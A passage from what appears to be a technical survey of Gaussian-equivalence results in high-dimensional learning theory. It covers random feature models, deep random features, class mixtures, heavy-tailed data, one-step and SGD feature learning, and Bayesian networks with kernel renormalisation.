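$$\tilde z_\ell=a_\ell W_\ell\,\tilde z_{\ell-1}+b_\ell\,\xi_\ell .$$

The covariance of $\tilde z_\ell$ then follows the layer-by-layer formula given earlier for one-bit weights. For the sign function, $r_\ell=1$ and $a_\ell^2=2/\pi$ at every layer. After two layers, 41 percent of a feature's variance is linear in $x$, and 36 percent is noise from the second layer. The other 23 percent is first-layer noise that has passed through $W_2$. This noise is correlated between features, so changing the constants in a one-layer surrogate does not produce the two-layer surrogate.

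Bosch, Panahi and Hassibi (2023), in *Precise Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Random Feature Models*, proved the equivalence by induction over the layers. They call a data set regular if different inputs are nearly perpendicular, all have nearly the same length, and the scaled data matrix has bounded singular values. Gaussian inputs are regular with high probability, and a random layer with an odd activation turns one regular data set into another. The proof replaces the top layer with a linear map plus noise while keeping the true output of the layers below, then applies the same argument further down. For any fixed number of layers, the training errors of the network and its surrogate differ by at most order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithms. The penalty must be smooth and strongly convex. (The published one-layer formula has a sign error in the noise coefficient, but the layered formula is correct.)

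The result on test error is narrower, covering only the squared loss and labels that are noisy weighted sums of the network's own last-layer features. In simulations with tanh and $n=1.5\,d$, networks with two hidden layers always had lower test error than networks with one. But the two networks learn different targets under this label model, so the comparison does not show that depth helps on a common task.

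Schröder, Cui and colleagues proved a similar theorem for ridge regression at about the same time, in *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning*. The target and the learner again share all their frozen layers and differ only in their output weights. The activation must be Lipschitz and have mean zero at each layer's scale, but it need not be odd. The limiting test error equals that of ridge regression on Gaussian vectors with the covariance of $z_L$.

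Schröder and colleagues make two conjectures that cover other convex losses and targets with their own depth, widths and activations. The first is that the test error equals that of a Gaussian model with the true covariances of the learner's features, of the target's features and between the two. The second, stronger conjecture is that the layered formula can supply these covariances. They tested the stronger one on learners with two hidden layers. For ridge regression at $d=500$, the targets were a linear function and a network with one hidden layer of sign units. For logistic regression at $d=1200$, both of the learner's hidden layers had 2,000 units. The averages over 20 runs agreed closely with the theory.

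The formula also accounts for a second peak in the learning curve. With widths of $4d$ and a small ridge penalty, the test error peaked near $n=d$, where the number of examples equals the dimension of the linear part, and near $n=4d$, where it equals the number of features. Going from one hidden layer to six with tanh raised the peak at $n=d$ and lowered the one at $n=4d$. With a linear activation clipped at $\pm2.2$, adding layers had the opposite effect. Schröder and colleagues attribute the difference to the total noise in the surrogate, which falls with depth for tanh and rises for the clipped function. As a share of the features' variance, however, the noise rises with depth for every nonlinear activation, because each layer turns part of the linear signal into noise.

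### Images from generative networks and real images

A generative network turns a vector of random numbers, the latent vector, into an image. Goldt and colleagues used such networks to test the equivalence on realistic inputs whose distribution they could still sample. They drew the latent vector from a Gaussian distribution and used a small teacher network with random weights to compute the label from that vector, not from the pixels. They conjecture that projections of the image and of the latent vector remain jointly Gaussian during training, even for deep trained generators, if the features are only weakly correlated.

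In three experiments, a student with two hidden units learned from a teacher with two hidden units. The student saw a new image at every training step.

| Generator | Latent numbers | Pixels |
|---|---|---|
| One random layer with sign activation | 800 | 8,000 |
| Five-layer convolutional network with random weights | 100 | 3,072 |
| Normalising flow trained on CIFAR-10 photographs | 3,072 | 3,072 |

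A normalising flow is a chain of invertible transformations, and this one had about 6.3 million trained parameters. In all three cases, the predicted test error and overlaps closely matched those from a single training run. Goldt and colleagues present the one-layer case as covered by their theorem, but the sign function has a jump, so it does not satisfy the theorem's smoothness condition, even in its relaxed Lipschitz form.

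A fourth experiment is closer to the random feature model. A convolutional generator trained on greyscale CIFAR-100 produced the images, a random layer with sign activation turned them into features, and logistic regression with $\lambda=0.01$ fitted the output weights. The predicted test error matched the simulations for several numbers of features and examples.

For trained generators, Goldt and colleagues made these predictions without activation constants. They generated many images and estimated two matrices from them, the covariance of the model's input vector and its covariance with the latent vector. The agreement supports replacing the inputs with Gaussian vectors that have the *measured* covariances, but it is not evidence that the linear-plus-noise formula gives the right covariance for photographs. The labels are also artificial, because they come from a teacher whose random weights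 are not chosen to favour directions in which the images are far from Gaussian. A label such as "cat" may well depend on such a direction.

Real data sets have no latent vector to sample. Bruno Loureiro and co-authors addressed this case in 2021 with a formula that takes covariance matrices as input and gives the error for any convex loss. For real images, one has to measure these matrices on the data set. Schröder and colleagues cite this work as numerical evidence that the equivalence extends to general feature maps, including features taken from trained networks. Like the experiments on generated images, it tests a Gaussian model with measured covariances.

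### One Gaussian per class

A single Gaussian surrogate can fail when the data have classes. Suppose that the features form two Gaussian clouds with identity covariance, centred at $m$ and $-m$ with $\|m\|=2$, and that the label $\pm1$ records the cloud. Along the direction of $m$, the features have variance $1+4=5$ and their average product with the label is 2. A Gaussian variable with variance 5 has an average absolute value of about 1.78, and its average product with a $\pm1$ label cannot exceed that, however the labels are assigned. A single Gaussian therefore cannot match even the second moments of the labelled data.

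The natural fix is to draw each class from its own Gaussian, with that class's mean and covariance. *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* proves that this gives the right training error if, within each class, the projections $\theta\cdot z$ are nearly Gaussian for all output weights $\theta$ that training may choose. The test errors also match if the Gaussian problem has a limit that changes smoothly under small perturbations, a condition similar to the one used earlier. The label may depend on the class, on a few projections of the features, or both.

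The paper verifies the condition on projections for random features of Gaussian mixtures under proportional scaling. If class $c$ has mean $m_c$ of bounded length, the weighted sum $w_j\cdot x$ shifts by $w_j\cdot m_c$, which is of order $1/\sqrt d$, and the mean of the feature shifts by about $\mu_1w_j\cdot m_c$. Each shift is small, but together they form the vector $\mu_1Wm_c$, whose length does not vanish. The linear part of the activation therefore carries the class structure into the features. The proof requires an activation with mean zero and three bounded derivatives, and it restricts training to output weights without dominant entries.

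An experiment on generated clothing images suggests that the result holds more widely, although no proof covers the trained generator. A conditional generative network, trained on Fashion-MNIST, produced images of each of its ten classes. Ridge and logistic regression then learned to separate odd-numbered classes from even-numbered ones using 1,176 random tanh features of these images. A mixture of ten Gaussians with matching means and covariances gave nearly the same training and test errors for both methods, at sample sizes up to about three times the dimension.

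A single Gaussian can sometimes replace data that form clusters. Federica Gerace and co-authors proved this for the training loss when the labels are random coin flips. Training on such labels does not favor weights aligned with the cluster means. Luca Pesce and co-authors (2023) studied labels that depend on the projection $u\cdot z$. A single Gaussian gives the same performance as the clustered data if all clusters have the same covariance and $u$ is uncorrelated with the cluster means. If $u$ is correlated with them, the trained weights reflect the difference between clusters, the distribution of predictions can have several peaks, and a single Gaussian may no longer suffice.

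### Classes that are not Gaussian themselves

A Gaussian per class can fail as well. Mai and Liao (2025), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-Dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, analyse data of the form

$$z=\sum_{k=1}^p(y\,s_k+e_k)\,v_k ,$$

where $y=\pm1$ is the class, the $v_k$ are fixed vectors, and the $e_k$ are independent with symmetric distributions, mean 0 and variance 1. Only a fixed number $q$ of the signals $s_k$ are nonzero, and the corresponding factors are called informative. Each class has mean $\pm m$, with $m=\sum_ks_kv_k$, and covariance $\Sigma=\sum_kv_kv_k^\top$.

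Let $\bar\theta$ be the average of the fitted weights over training sets. On a new example the prediction behaves like

$$t=y\,\bar\theta\cdot m+\sum_{k=1}^q\psi_k\,e_k+\sigma_0G,\qquad \psi_k=\bar\theta\cdot v_k,$$

where $G$ is a standard Gaussian and $\sigma_0$ the size of the remaining fluctuations. The thousands of uninformative factors average out to a Gaussian. The few informative ones do not, because the classifier gives each of them substantial weight. The prediction is Gaussian within each class only if the informative factors are.

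The loss determines whether this also changes the classifier. Let $h(t,y)$ be minus the slope of the loss at the prediction that the model would make for this example after training on it. This is the pull that the example exerts on the weights. Mai and Liao obtain

$$\bar\theta=(2\lambda I+\zeta\Sigma)^{-1}\Big(\eta\,m+\sum_{k=1}^q\omega_kv_k\Big),\qquad \omega_k=\mathbb E[h\,e_k]+\zeta\psi_k,$$

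with $\zeta=-\mathbb E[\partial h/\partial t]$ and $\eta=\mathbb E[y\,h]$. If $e_k$ is Gaussian, Stein's identity gives $\mathbb E[h\,e_k]=-\zeta\psi_k$, and the correction $\omega_k$ vanishes. For the squared loss, $h$ is a linear function of $t$ with slope $-\zeta$, so $\omega_k$ vanishes whatever the distribution of $e_k$. The other constants then depend only on second moments. Squared loss thus produces a classifier with the same limiting behaviour on the real data and on the Gaussian mixture, and on any given test set the two make the same proportion of errors.

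The error on the true data can still differ greatly from the Gaussian mixture's prediction. In one example, the $v_k$ are orthonormal, $n=4p$, and the only informative factor has $s_1=1.5$ and $e_1=\pm1$ with equal probability. Training uses squared loss and a very large ridge penalty, so $\hat\theta$ is proportional to the average of $y_iz_i$, and $\psi_1/\sigma_0=3$. The classifier is wrong on true data only when $e_1$ opposes the label and the Gaussian part exceeds 1.5 standard deviations toward the wrong class, which happens 3.3 percent of the time. On the Gaussian mixture the error is 7.7 percent. The classifier trained on the mixture also has 3.3 percent error on the true data.

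The squared *test error* would agree in this example, as it does under quadratic scaling. For other losses, such as the logistic loss, the factors' distribution can also change the direction of the fitted weights. Mai and Liao point out that the squared loss, which is the best convex loss for Gaussian mixtures in high dimension, is therefore no longer the best in general when the informative factors are not Gaussian. Their theorem covers convex losses with a continuous slope, including the logistic and squared hinge losses, but not the ordinary hinge loss.

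### Vectors of very different lengths

Heavy-tailed data often contain a few examples with much larger norm than the rest. The usual model is a Gaussian vector $g$ times an independent random scale $a$, like the random factor that changed the spectrum of the sample covariance earlier. The projection $\theta\cdot(ag)$ is Gaussian for a fixed $a$ but not when $a$ varies. This is true for every $\theta$, so spreading the weights evenly does not make the projection Gaussian.

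Even the squared loss is not safe. For least squares with no penalty, $n>p$ and isotropic $g$, the leave-one-out argument shows that label noise of variance $\tau^2$ adds $\tau^2V\,\mathbb E[a^2]$ to the test error, where

$$\frac pn=\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{a^2V}{1+a^2V}\right].$$

Suppose $n=2p$, and $a^2$ is 0.5 for 90% of examples and 5.5 for the other 10%, so its average is 1. Then $V\approx1.67$, compared with $V=1$ for Gaussian data with the same covariance. The few long examples have a disproportionate influence on the fit, and the many short ones carry less information about the weights.

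Mai and Liao cite two results on inputs whose scale varies between examples. El Karoui (2018) found that the error of ridge-regularised regression depends on the distribution of the scale $a$ but not on that of the entries of $g$. Adomaityte and co-authors (2024) found the same dependence on $a$ for classification of two heavy-tailed classes. A surrogate that keeps the scale of each example and makes the rest Gaussian can still work.

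### The condition for a Gaussian prediction

Yaakoubi and colleagues give a criterion for data without random scales, and it does not assume a factor model. For a new example $z$ independent of the training set,

$$\hat\theta\cdot z\;\approx\;\bar\theta\cdot z+\alpha\,G,\qquad \alpha^2=\operatorname{tr}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\theta)\,\mathrm{Cov}(z)\big],$$

where $G$ is a standard Gaussian independent of $z$. The second term comes from the randomness of the training set and is always Gaussian. By a classical theorem of Cramér, a sum of two independent variables is Gaussian only if both are. The prediction is therefore Gaussian exactly when $\bar\theta\cdot z$ is.

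This covers the cases above. With random labels $\bar\theta$ has no component along the cluster means, and $\bar\theta\cdot z$ shows no clusters. With informative factors it inherits their distribution. If $z$ is Gaussian given a few hidden variables $s$, with mean $m(s)$ and covariance $\Sigma(s)$, the prediction becomes

$$m(s)\cdot\bar\theta+\sqrt{\bar\theta^\top\Sigma(s)\,\bar\theta+\alpha^2}\;G .$$

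Either the changing mean or the changing variance can make it non-Gaussian. The conditional surrogate of Wen and colleagues has the same structure, with $s$ coming from the label's direction.

With squared loss and a linear target, a Gaussian surrogate still gives the right error, as noted earlier. Yaakoubi and colleagues show how this breaks down for other losses, using

$$(1-\eta)(t-y)^2+\eta\,|t-y| ,$$

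where $\eta$ goes from 0 to 1, and inputs with independent two-humped entries, $p=30$ and $n=50$. At $\eta=0$ the predictions were visibly non-Gaussian, yet Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance gave the right test error. For $\eta>0$ they did not. The absolute value has a kink, so for $\eta>0$ this example falls outside the smoothness assumptions of the theory.

Their other example trains a linear classifier on the raw pixels of MNIST handwritten digits to separate 3s and 6s from 4s and 7s. The scores within a class did not follow a Gaussian curve with the same mean and variance, but the non-Gaussian formula matched their histogram closely. The scores may be non-Gaussian partly because each class combines two digits with different average images. The Gaussian formula also gave the wrong classification performance, as did training and testing on Gaussian data with matched moments.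 So Gaussian models with measured covariances can succeed on some image tasks and fail on others.

The general formula depends on two unproved steps. Yaakoubi and colleagues conjecture that the comparison inequality used for Gaussian problems extends to non-Gaussian data, and the formula also assumes that the fitted weights are asymptotically Gaussian. The data must also satisfy a Poincaré inequality like the one that Hu and Lu used for Gaussian vectors. Lipschitz transformations of Gaussian vectors, which include many generative networks, satisfy it, but vectors with widely varying lengths do not.

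A practitioner can check the criterion without solving any equations by fitting the model on several independent training sets, averaging the weights to approximate $\bar\theta$, and plotting the projections of held-out examples onto the average. If the surrogate has one Gaussian per class, each class needs a separate plot. The training sets need to have the size of interest, because $\bar\theta$ depends on $n/p$. Averaging reduces the Gaussian term, which can hide departures from Gaussianity. For example, if $\bar\theta\cdot z$ takes two equally likely values and supplies half of the prediction's variance, its excess kurtosis is $-2$, but that of a single fit's predictions is only $-0.5$. Averaging four fits gives about $-1.3$.

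For two classes with means $\pm m$ and Gaussian noise of covariance $C$, the theory gives $\bar\theta$ proportional to $(2\lambda I+\zeta C)^{-1}m$. When the noise variance varies across directions, this vector can point in a quite different direction from $m$, so projecting onto the difference between the class means is not an adequate shortcut.

The most direct test is to generate Gaussian data with the measured means and covariances, train the same model on them, and compare the errors. This also detects cases where the predictions are not Gaussian but the Gaussian data still give the correct error. The test requires enough examples to estimate a $p\times p$ covariance matrix accurately, usually many more than the $n$ used for training.

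## First-layer weights that have been trained

Every surrogate so far assumes that the first-layer weights are independent of the training data. The first gradient step on the first layer breaks this independence by tilting all the weight vectors towards one direction computed from the labels. The step size determines how much of the Gaussian description still holds.

### What one gradient step does

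Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, analysed the network $f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt p}\sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$ under proportional scaling. The initial output weights $a_j$ are random with variance $1/p$, so the network's output starts close to zero. Ba and colleagues hold the $a_j$ fixed, take one gradient step on $W$ with the squared loss, and then fit new output weights by ridge regression. With step size $\eta$, row $j$ moves by approximately

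$$\eta\,a_j\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x_i)\,x_i\;\approx\;\eta\,\mu_1a_j\,\beta,\qquad \beta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_ix_i .$$

The second expression replaces $\sigma'$ by its average, $\mu_1$. The vector $\beta$ is the same for all rows, so the change in $W$ is close to the rank-one matrix $\eta\mu_1\,a\beta^\top$. Each row of the remainder is about as long as the corresponding row of this matrix, but the remainder's rows all point in different directions. Its largest singular value therefore shrinks like $\eta/\sqrt p$, up to logarithms, while that of the rank-one matrix is of order $\eta$.

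The direction $\beta$ is a noisy estimate of the linear part of the target. If the label is $f(u\cdot x)$ plus noise of variance $\tau^2$, the cosine $\zeta$ of the angle between $\beta$ and $u$ satisfies

$$\zeta^2=\frac{f_1^2}{f_1^2+\frac dn\left(\mathbb E[f(G)^2]+\tau^2\right)} .$$

For noiseless sign labels, $\zeta$ is 0.75 with two examples per input dimension and 0.93 with ten. If the target has no linear part, as with $h_2(u\cdot x)$, $\beta$ carries no information about $u$ in this limit.

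### Small steps

If $\eta$ stays fixed as the dimensions grow, each row moves by a distance of order $1/\sqrt p$. With tanh units, sign labels, $d=p=1000$, $n=2d$ and $\eta=1$, a typical row moves by about 0.02. Its overlap with $u$ changes by about 0.015, which is less than the 0.03 that a random row has by chance. The rows stay nearly perpendicular to one another and to $u$, as the central limit theorem for projections requires.

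Ba and colleagues prove that Gaussian equivalence holds here, with the updated weights $W_1$ in the surrogate $\mu_1W_1x+\mu_*\xi$. It also holds after several such steps. The small changes in overlap have a common pattern, so they add up over $p$ features. The linear part of the features becomes more aligned with $u$, and ridge regression has a lower test error on these features than on the initial random ones. But the surrogate is still a noisy linear model, so its error cannot fall below $f_*^2$, the power of the target's nonlinear part.

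A step of order $\sqrt p$ moves every row by a distance of order 1, so the overlaps with $u$ no longer vanish. For certain targets, Ba and colleagues prove that ridge regression after such a step achieves a test error below $f_*^2$. Under proportional scaling, ridge regression on random features or on a rotationally invariant kernel cannot do this.

Both results use a second, independent data set to train the output weights $\theta$. Splitting the data restores part of the third premise, because $W_1$ is then independent of the examples used to train $\theta$. However, $W_1$ still depends on the rule that produces the labels, and this dependence breaks the equivalence when the step is large.

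### Steps in between

Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, filled the gap between the two cases with steps of size $n^\alpha$ for $0<\alpha<\frac12$. After the step, the weighted sum entering unit $j$ is roughly $w_j\cdot x+s_jt$, with $s_j=\eta\mu_1a_j$ and $t=\beta\cdot x$. Expanding the activation in the shift $s_jt$ and dropping negligible terms gives

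$$z_j\approx\sigma(w_j\cdot x)+\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\frac{\mu_k}{\sqrt{k!}}\,(\eta\mu_1a_j)^k\,(\beta\cdot x)^k .$$

The first term is the untrained feature. Each further term is a power of $\beta\cdot x$ times a fixed vector of $p$ coefficients, so it can add one spike to the spectrum of the feature matrix. The length of the $k$-th coefficient vector is of order $\eta^kp^{(1-k)/2}$, because $a_j$ is of order $1/\sqrt p$. The $k$-th spike rises above the bulk when this length diverges, that is, when $\alpha>\frac{k-1}{2k}$. The thresholds for $k=1,2,3,4$ are $0,\frac14,\frac13,\frac38$, and they approach $\frac12$ as $k$ grows.

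| Spikes $\ell$ | Range of $\alpha$ | Step size at $n=1000$, ignoring constants | Polynomial added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1/4 | 1 to 5.6 | Linear |
| 2 | 1/4 to 1/3 | 5.6 to 10 | Quadratic |
| 3 | 1/3 to 3/8 | 10 to 13 | Cubic |
| 4 | 3/8 to 2/5 | 13 to 16 | Quartic |

With one spike the network still learns only linear functions, and with a second it also learns part of the target's quadratic component. In the limit, the errors are constant within each range of $\alpha$ and jump at its edges. Moniri and colleagues give explicit test errors for one and two spikes and a formula for the training error for any number of spikes. The formula requires $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_\ell$ to be nonzero, so for the ReLU, whose $\mu_3$ is zero, it applies only up to $\ell=2$.

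The linear-plus-noise surrogate cannot represent a term such as $(\beta\cdot x)^2$. Moniri and colleagues first prove that the untrained features plus the $\ell$ spikes give the same limiting training and test errors as the trained features. They then keep the spikes and replace only the untrained part, $\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$, with $\mu_1w_j\cdot x+\mu_*\xi_j$. They use a matrix identity for low-rank changes to separate the spikes from the rest, and random matrix theory to compute the remaining traces. The argument uses the closed formula for the squared loss, so it does not need Hu and Lu's assumption that the activation is odd.

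The first spike lowers the test error by an amount proportional to $f_1^2\zeta^2$, and the second by an amount proportional to $f_2^2\zeta^4$. The powers of $\zeta$ follow from the earlier rule for Hermite polynomials of correlated Gaussians, so an imperfect estimate of $u$ shrinks the improvement by a larger factor at higher degree.

The simulations used a shifted ReLU with $n=1000$, $p=500$ and $d=300$. One target was linear with label noise of variance 1, and the other replaced the noise with a quadratic part of the same variance. Both have $\zeta^2=0.625$, so the linear spike helps equally with each. The errors for the two targets fell together up to $\alpha=\frac14$ and separated between $\frac14$ and $\frac13$. Since $\zeta^4\approx0.39$, functions of $\beta\cdot x$ can capture at most 39 percent of the quadratic part. At $n=1000$, the window for learning the quadratic part spans less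 than a factor of two in step size, so the theory's sharp transitions appear gradual.

### The full-size step

At $\alpha=\frac12$ the shift $s_jt$ is of order 1 in every feature, and no finite number of spikes suffices. Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, treat this case by conditioning on the projection $\kappa=v\cdot x$, where $v$ is the unit vector along the spike in the weights. (They normalise the network differently and call this a step of order $d$.) All initial output weights are equal, so the step shifts every unit's input by the same amount $r\kappa$. Given $\kappa$, the features are ordinary random features with a shifted activation, and the three constants become functions:

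$$\tilde z=m_0(\kappa)\mathbf 1+m_1(\kappa)\,Wx+m_*(\kappa)\,\xi,\qquad m_0(\kappa)=\mathbb E\big[\sigma(\sqrt c\,G+r\kappa)\big].$$

Here $W$ is the rest of the weight matrix, whose rows have squared length $c$, and $m_1$ and $m_*$ are the linear coefficient and residual strength of the shifted activation. This has the same form as the conditional Gaussian surrogate for quadratic scaling, but the non-Gaussian part comes from the weights and needs only $n\propto d$ examples. The fitted model is nonlinear in $\kappa$ and linear in all other directions. If the initial output weights are equal, the model can combine only two functions of $\kappa$, namely $m_0(\kappa)$ and $\kappa\,m_1(\kappa)$. More functions are available if the initial output weights take several distinct values.

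In one simulation, the activation and the target were both tanh, with $d=p=2000$ and $2d$ examples for the output weights. Without the gradient step, the network's average output along $u$ was a straight line. After a gradient step on a first batch of $2.5d$ examples, it followed the tanh curve closely. The formulas of Cui and colleagues give $\zeta=0.84$ and $r=1.1$ for this case, so the shift is as large as the random part of the weighted sum.

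Cui and colleagues' test-error formula relies on the replica method and an approximation. The part of the gradient that differs from row to row is no longer negligible, and they model it as extra independent random weights, which only raises $c$ above 1. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features* (2024) shows that this part is not the same in all directions when the size of the first batch is proportional to $d$, but the approximation still agreed closely with simulations for all the usual activations that Cui and colleagues tried. *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks after One Gradient Step* (2025) extends the conditional equivalence to Gaussian mixtures by conditioning on the class as well as the spike projection.

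Yatin Dandi and co-authors proved in 2023 that a single gradient step with a batch size proportional to $d$ can find only one direction, even if the label depends on several.

### Training both layers with stochastic gradient descent

Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, track both layers over a number of training steps proportional to $d$, with one new example per step. The width is also proportional to $d$, and the label depends on a fixed number of directions. They split each first-layer weight vector into a part along those directions and a part perpendicular to them.

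The complement carries no information about the label, but it does not remain random noise during training. Each update adds the matrix $-\frac{\eta}{p}\,v g^\top$ to it, where $g$ is the input's component perpendicular to the label's directions and $v_j$ is the prediction error times $a_j\sigma'(w_j\cdot x)$. The direction $g$ is uniformly random, but all $p$ units share the same error, so they move along $g$ by related amounts. Over thousands of steps, these movements create outlying eigenvalues, or spikes, in the matrix of inner products between the units' complements. With a ReLU network, a tanh target and $d=p=1000$, the largest eigenvalue after 2,000 steps was about 63, compared with an upper edge of 4 at initialization. The spike is about 5.5 percent of the average variance in the complement, but 40 percent of the average variance along the label's direction.

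The surrogate in this work is a Gaussian model of the weight updates and leaves the nonlinear features alone. Demir and Doğan keep the ordinary updates for the output weights and for the part of $W$ along the label's directions. They replace the complement's update by

$$F_{t+1}=(I-\Lambda_t)\,F_t+\zeta_t ,$$

where the rows of $F_t$ are the complements, $\Lambda_t$ reproduces the average pull of the gradient, and $\zeta_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise with the covariance between units that the true update has. The noise is independent of the example that drives the other updates.

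They prove that the difference between the test errors of the two procedures tends to zero, uniformly over the whole run. For Gaussian inputs, the weighted sums from the complement are exactly Gaussian given the weights, so the test error depends on $F_t$ only through $F_tF_t^\top$. The two procedures change this matrix and the other variables by the same average amount at each step, up to an error of order $d^{-3/2}$, and over order $d$ steps these errors add up to order $d^{-1/2}$. The theorem does not cover training error on a fixed data set, since each example is used only once.

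It requires a bounded target and an activation that is bounded along with its first three derivatives, which excludes the ReLU. In simulations at $d=500$ over 10,000 steps, the curves also agreed for a ReLU target. In another simulation, with a ReLU network and $d=p=300$, freezing the directions of the complements and training only their lengths and the rest of the network gave a lower test error than full training. Freezing removes the spikes but also stops the complements from growing, so the experiment does not show which of the two raised the test error under full training.

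### Bayesian networks with all weights inferred

A Bayesian treatment avoids modelling the training algorithm by averaging predictions over the posterior, the distribution of all the weights given the training set. In the standard theoretical test, a target network with the same architecture and unknown random weights generates the labels. The average prediction then has the smallest expected squared error of any method.

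With $n$ proportional to $d$ and hidden layers of width proportional to $d$, training the inner weights gains little. Hugo Cui and co-authors conjectured in 2023 that the network reduces to a linear model with Gaussian noise, and Francesco Camilli and co-authors have since proved it. For one hidden layer with a centred activation and output weights of mean zero, the label behaves like

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt p}\sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x)\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{\mu_1}{\sqrt p}\sum_j a_j\,w_j\cdot x+\mu_*\,\xi ,$$

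where $\xi$ is a single Gaussian noise variable. The $d$ coefficients of the linear function are all that order $d$ examples can determine. More examples per dimension lower the error only to $\mu_*^2$ above the label noise, or 0.091 for a centred ReLU.

Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, take $n$ of order $d^2$, so that there are about as many examples as inner weights. They keep one Gaussian assumption. Draw several weight matrices from the posterior, add that of the target, and feed all these networks the same new input. The assumption is that their outputs are jointly Gaussian over the choice of input. The outputs are sums over $p$ features, as in the earlier theorems, but every $W$ except the target's now depends on the training data. The covariance of the outputs of networks $a$ and $b$ follows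 from the Hermite expansion:

$$\sum_{k\ge1}\mu_k^2\,Q_k^{ab},\qquad Q_k^{ab}=\frac1p\sum_{i,j}a_ia_j\,(w_i^a\cdot w_j^b)^k .$$

The numbers $Q_k$ generalise the overlaps $Q$ and $R$ used for fixed weights. Order $d^2$ examples determine the degree-1 part completely and the degree-2 part gradually. The parts of degree 3 and higher have too many coefficients to learn one by one, so they act as noise unless the individual rows of $W$ line up with the target's rows. If all output weights are $\pm1$ and a matched pair of rows has overlap $q$, these parts contribute

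$$\sum_{k\ge3}\mu_k^2\,(1-q^k)$$

to the test error. Below a critical number of examples, $q=0$ and the theory does not depend on whether the inner weights are Gaussian or binary. Above it, $q$ becomes positive, a change that Barbier and colleagues call specialisation. With unequal output weights the units specialise in order of size, since the labels depend most on the units with the largest $|a_j|$. An odd activation has no quadratic part to learn in the meantime, so the test error stays constant up to the threshold and then drops suddenly.

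A linear-plus-noise description of the hidden layer is no longer justified once the hidden units specialise. It relies on $(w_i\cdot w_j)^3$ being negligible for distinct weight vectors, but an overlap of 0.9 gives 0.73.

Barbier and colleagues cannot prove the Gaussian assumption, so they tested its consequences. They sampled the posterior by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Gaussian inner weights, mostly at $d=150$ and $p=75$, and by Metropolis–Hastings for binary weights. Test errors and measured overlaps matched the theory closely when sampling started from the target's weights. From a random start, a ReLU network with equal output weights stayed at the error of the unspecialised solution, and the optimiser Adam also ended near it. For tanh with equal output weights, both starts reached the specialised solution. With discrete output weights, algorithms could find the specialised solution from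 a random start, but the time they needed grew exponentially with $d$.

The agreement tests the Gaussian assumption together with several other approximations, and Barbier and colleagues do not expect their formulas to be exact. For the activation $t^2$ with Gaussian weights, the equations predict specialisation if applied naively, but a rigorous result rules it out. In this case the labels depend on $W$ only through a matrix like $W^\top W$, which does not change when the rows are rotated among themselves, so the rows cannot be identified from any amount of data.

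A companion work, *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025), extends the theory to several hidden layers and finds that specialisation starts in the first layers and spreads to later ones. On the same task, a random feature model with about 34,000 features and a tuned ridge penalty did worse than the trained Bayesian network, which had about 11,000 weights.

### Rescaled kernels

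Another group of theories makes no assumption about a target network. It takes a fixed training set, lets the width $p$ grow in proportion to $n$, and asks how the posterior differs from that of the infinitely wide network, which is a Gaussian process with kernel $K$. For one hidden layer and a single output, the answer is that the predictions are those of a Gaussian process with kernel $qK$, where $q$ is a number fixed by the data. Physicists call this kernel renormalisation. *Predictive power of a Bayesian effective action* (2024) gives the theory for one hidden layer. If the squared loss corresponds to label noise of variance $T$, $q$ minimises

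$$q-\ln q+\frac1p\ln\det\!\Big(I+\frac{q}{T}K\Big)+\frac1p\,y^\top(T\,I+qK)^{-1}y ,$$

where $K$ is the $n\times n$ kernel matrix of the training inputs. The first two terms favour $q=1$, and at infinite width they are all that remains. The last two are those of ordinary Gaussian process regression.

As $T$ tends to zero the minimum has a simple form. Let $m=y^\top K^{-1}y/n$, which is about 1 if the labels are as large as the kernel leads one to expect. Setting the derivative to zero gives

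$$q^2+\Big(\frac np-1\Big)q-\frac np\,m=0 .$$

For $n=p$ the solution is $q=\sqrt m$, so the kernel doubles for labels with $m=4$. This increases the spread of the predictions but does not change their average, because $q$ cancels from $qK(x,X)\,(qK)^{-1}y$. For $T>0$, multiplying the kernel by $q$ has the same effect on the average prediction as dividing the ridge penalty $T$ by $q$.

The Gaussian assumption behind this result applies to a weighted sum of one random hidden unit's outputs over the $n$ fixed inputs, not to the projections $\theta\cdot z$. If this sum is Gaussian over the draw of the unit, then the average of its square over $p$ independent units is distributed as the expected square times $\chi^2_p/p$, where $\chi^2_p$ is a chi-squared variable with $p$ degrees of freedom. The factor $\chi^2_p/p$ is $q$ before the data affect it.

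Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, extend the rescaling to $L$ hidden layers. They assume that each layer's kernel, after passing through the infinite-width kernel maps of the layers above, fluctuates like a Wishart matrix, the matrix of inner products of Gaussian features. This assumption is exact for linear networks. For a single output, it multiplies the kernel of the infinitely wide deep network by a product $q_1q_2\cdots q_L$. They stress that it differs from treating each layer's weighted sums as Gaussian, which would return the infinite-width result, and from making each layer's outputs Gaussian in turn. For one hidden layer, though, it gives the kernel the same distribution as Gaussian features would.

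They tested the assumption far from typical values, because $n$ examples can move $q$ far from 1. For one layer of 200 units, the probability of $q$ near 2 is roughly $e^{-31}$ under the chi-squared law and $e^{-50}$ under a Gaussian with the same variance. Measured probabilities for real images followed the chi-squared law much better than the Gaussian. The agreement was close for erf and worse for the ReLU, and it got worse with depth.

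They also sampled the posterior of networks with 200 units per layer on pairs of classes from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 image sets, and on Gaussian data. The theory accounted for 95 to 99 percent of the difference between finite and infinite width in training and test error. It fails when the network is deep and $n/p$ is large. With ReLU units, $n=2.5p$ and at least six hidden layers, the training and test errors stayed on a long plateau during sampling and then fell to much lower values, which the theory does not predict. Four samplers reached the same lower errors, and the drop was sharper in larger networks.

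### Where the theories differ

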